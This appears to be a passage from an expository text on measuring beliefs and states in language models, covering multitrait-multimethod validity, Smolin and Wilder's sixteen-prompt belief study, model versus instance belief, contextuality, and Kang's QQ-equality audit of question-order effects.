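m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

A stability test measures the same quantity with a changed instrument, such as one retrained on new data, whereas an ordinary robustness test keeps the instrument and changes its input. The sparse autoencoders were similarly unstable, since they learned different features from different random seeds.

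Researchers first have to decide which versions of a measurement are legitimate. An instrument for surface temperature measures something different from one for air temperature, so it is not a faulty version of it. The same question applies to Noël's framings for evaluation awareness, since some of them may describe different situations.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure. Two bad thermometers can disagree about a real temperature. But scientists have many other reasons to believe in temperature, and far fewer to believe that a model has a single state of evaluation awareness.

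### Agreement between unlike instruments

If similar instruments agree, the cause may be a flaw they share, such as response bias in two questionnaires. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test in 1959. Researchers should measure several traits, each by several different methods, and compare all the correlations. These invented figures show how it works for two traits and two methods:

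| | Rating of focus | Wellbeing probe | Focus probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of wellbeing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rating of focus | | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Wellbeing probe | | | 0.20 |

The rating and the probe correlate at 0.50 for wellbeing and 0.45 for focus. A rating of one trait correlates with a probe for the other at only 0.10 or 0.15, so the instruments do seem to distinguish the traits. But the wellbeing and focus ratings correlate with each other at 0.60. The use of ratings therefore affects the results more than the trait does, which fails Campbell and Fiske's criterion that different measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits made with the same method.

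In Martorell and Bianchi's real data, the matching probe was usually not the best predictor of a rating, so the data fail even the easier comparison. By contrast, the verbaliser and the attribution graph used on Claude Opus 4.6 both suggested that the model had worked out a sum itself before it saw the rigged calculator's result. The evidence for a state that exists apart from the measurement is therefore much stronger for a precomputed sum than for wellbeing.

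### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to very different questions. They used three settings, with 500 cases in each:

- In a medical setting, the model read a profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In a social setting, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a certain player was one.
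- In a scientific setting, it read about an experiment in social science and judged which of two conditions had the higher average result.

Each case has an unknown fact that is either true or false. The model answered 16 separate prompts about it, which in the medical setting were:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Estimate the probability of kidney disease |
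| Probability in five categories | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as an unnecessary screening |

The last three examples are the same decision in different words. The bet breaks even when 4p = 1 − p, or p = 0.2, and the costs also imply a threshold of 20%. A model with a definite belief about the patient should make the same choice in all three.

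Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, for each case. They describe each decision *j* by the equation

logit P(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the log of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope βⱼ has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model acts 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.2 and 94% of the time when *z* is 0.5. The point where it acts half the time is its effective threshold. For the prompt that asks for a number, the equations make the average answer equal to *z*, which fixes the scale.

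These restrictions are essential because, with flexible enough equations, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, much as a flexible alignment map can match any algorithm to a network. The equations also treat the 16 answers as independent once *z* is known, so *z* has to account for all the correlation among them.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. They estimated *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success with the *concordance index*, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values. For the most capable of the nine models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower, and the results broadly followed a general ranking of capability. Using two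 underlying numbers instead of one, or curves instead of the simple equation, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

A harder test predicted decisions in a form or a setting that had played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate equations with a shared one, in which τ is the threshold that the prompt implies:

logit P(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models even when both the form and the setting were new, with AUROCs close to 1, but became much worse for the others. The accurate predictions are stronger evidence of belief than the first test, because equations fitted to each prompt could also capture habits unrelated to belief.

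The weaker models' thresholds also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief, since its decisions varied with *z*, but not hold them as probabilities that it can apply to any rule. In the best models, the effect of wording largely disappeared. The probability these models gave when asked for a number had over 90% of the power of all their other answers together to predict *z*.

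An interpretationist can reasonably take these results as evidence that the best models have beliefs about such cases. A realist would also want to find *z* in the activations, for example by training a probe to predict *z*, steering the model along the probe's direction, and checking whether all 16 answers move together. A constructivist can accept the results too, because the models reasoned about the case before each answer and might have worked out the same probability each time, as with the multiplication. But the results count against the view that each question produces an unrelated answer.

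The study covers only facts that are either true or false, and only single decisions. It doesn't show that one number could describe a model's view of a question with many possible answers, or a mood or preference for which no correct answer exists. Smolin and Wilder also kept only the cases in which they could read all 16 answers, which excluded few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

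### Which entity has the belief?

Even if a model answers consistently, it is unclear what has the belief. It could be the model itself, meaning the weights that every conversation shares, or an *instance*, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. Some philosophers suggest something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular character.

Smolin and Wilder compared models with instances by asking Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a case without giving a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each setting, then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability. If the belief belonged entirely to the model, the answer should not depend on which piece of reasoning preceded it. But the choice of reasoning typically explained about half the variance in the answers to the same case.

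They then had the models answer all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a large margin. But answers from a different instance usually had some predictive value too. Both the instance and the model therefore matter, and a researcher who averages over many conversations may report a belief that no single instance has. The study did not test characters, though a model playing a flat-earther would presumably give different answers again.

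### When no fixed set of answers is possible

Some patterns of answers would show that a model had not fixed all its answers in advance. Suppose a researcher has three yes-or-no questions and asks two of them in each conversation. Whichever two the researcher picks, the model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

No fixed set of yes-or-no answers to A, B and C can make every pair differ. If the answer to A is "yes" and the answer to B is "no", the answer to C has to match one of them. Choosing a fixed set at random before each conversation does not help. In any set, at most two of the three pairs differ, so the probabilities of disagreement for the three pairs can add up to at most 2. In this example, they add up to 3.

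This is an extreme case of *contextuality*, in which the answers depend on which questions are asked together in a way that no answers fixed in advance could reproduce. Some measurements in quantum physics show a milder form. But a language model could produce the pattern simply by answering the first question at random and then giving the opposite answer to the second. Its first answer is already in the conversation when it reads the second question, so it can directly influence its second. The pattern also doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, because a model with firm beliefs could produce it by contradicting itself on purpose.

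### The order of two questions

Psychologists have also used the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how the order of questions affects people's answers, without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) applied one of their predictions to a language model.

In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then answered the same question about Al Gore. The other half answered in the opposite order. The table shows how many said "yes":

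| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The order changed both ratings, but it hardly changed how often people gave different answers about the two men. The probability of this was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question", says that these two probabilities should be the same:

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

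It holds approximately across 72 sets of data, most of them from national surveys.

In the simplest quantum model, a person's state is a direction on a plane, and each question has a "yes" direction and a "no" direction at right angles to each other. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the person's state and that answer's direction. Giving the answer then moves the state onto that direction, which makes precise the idea that measurement changes what it measures.

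Suppose the "yes" directions for A and B are 30 degrees apart. The second answer matches the first with probability cos² 30°, or 75%, whichever question comes first. Someone whose state starts exactly on "yes" to A will always say "yes" to A if it comes first, but only 62.5% of the time if it comes after B. The order changes how often they say "yes" to A, but the two answers differ 25% of the time in either order, so the equality holds.

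However, Kang proves that an ordinary process can satisfy the equality too. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer the second question independently. If *a* and *b* are the chances of a "yes" to each question when it comes first, then

P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly. With *r* at 0.44, the repetition formula predicts that Gore's rating falls to 60% and Clinton's rises to 58%, close to the real figures. It also predicts that 28% of people would give different answers, but only about 22% did. Kang cites other survey evidence against repetition as an explanation of people's answers. Even so, satisfying the equality is not enough to show that a quantum model is right.

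A violation is no easier to interpret. Kang adapts a criterion for contextuality that allows for the direct influence of one question on the next. Answers count as contextual only if the absolute value of *q* is larger than the sum of the sizes of the changes in each question's "yes" rate when the order is switched. In the Gallup poll, that sum is 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15 and *q* is 0.004, so the answers are not contextual.

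Answers that follow a simple rule could exceed even this limit. Suppose a model answers the first question "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If A came first, it gives B the opposite answer, and if B came first, it gives A the same answer. Each question gets "yes" half the time in both orders, so the total is 0, but *q* is 1. The criterion would count these answers as contextual, although the model needs only its earlier answer and the order of the questions to produce them.

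Kang's audit tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. For each pair, Kang read the model's probabilities for the first answer, put each possible answer into the conversation in turn, and read the probabilities for the second. Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02 and 13 violated it. None was clearly contextual, though two were too close to the limit to classify.

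We can learn little from these counts about how the model answers, because its answers hardly varied. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the measured probabilities were above 99% for one option. A survey of people produces a spread of answers, but a model that always gives one option all the probability will either always or never give different answers to two questions, so *q* can only be −1, 0 or 1. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent left seven of the eight pairs tested this way just as one-sided.

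The results also depended on which option was labeled A and which B. For one pair, *q* was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 describes neither. Of the 13 pairs that Kang tested with both assignments, four satisfied the equality with one assignment and violated it with the other.

Another pair of questions shows how easily a model can satisfy the equality. When question A came first, the model answered "yes" to both questions 39% of the time and "no" to both otherwise. When B came first, it always answered "no" to both. Order had a large effect, but the equality still held because the two answers never differed from each other.

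Kang suggests that answers from many personas or models might provide the missing variation, since a survey also combines answers from many people. Repeatedly sampling one model would not imitate a population in the same way. But combining answers can hide violations, because a positive *q* for one persona may cancel a negative *q* for another. Researchers would therefore need to report the result for each persona or model as well as the average.
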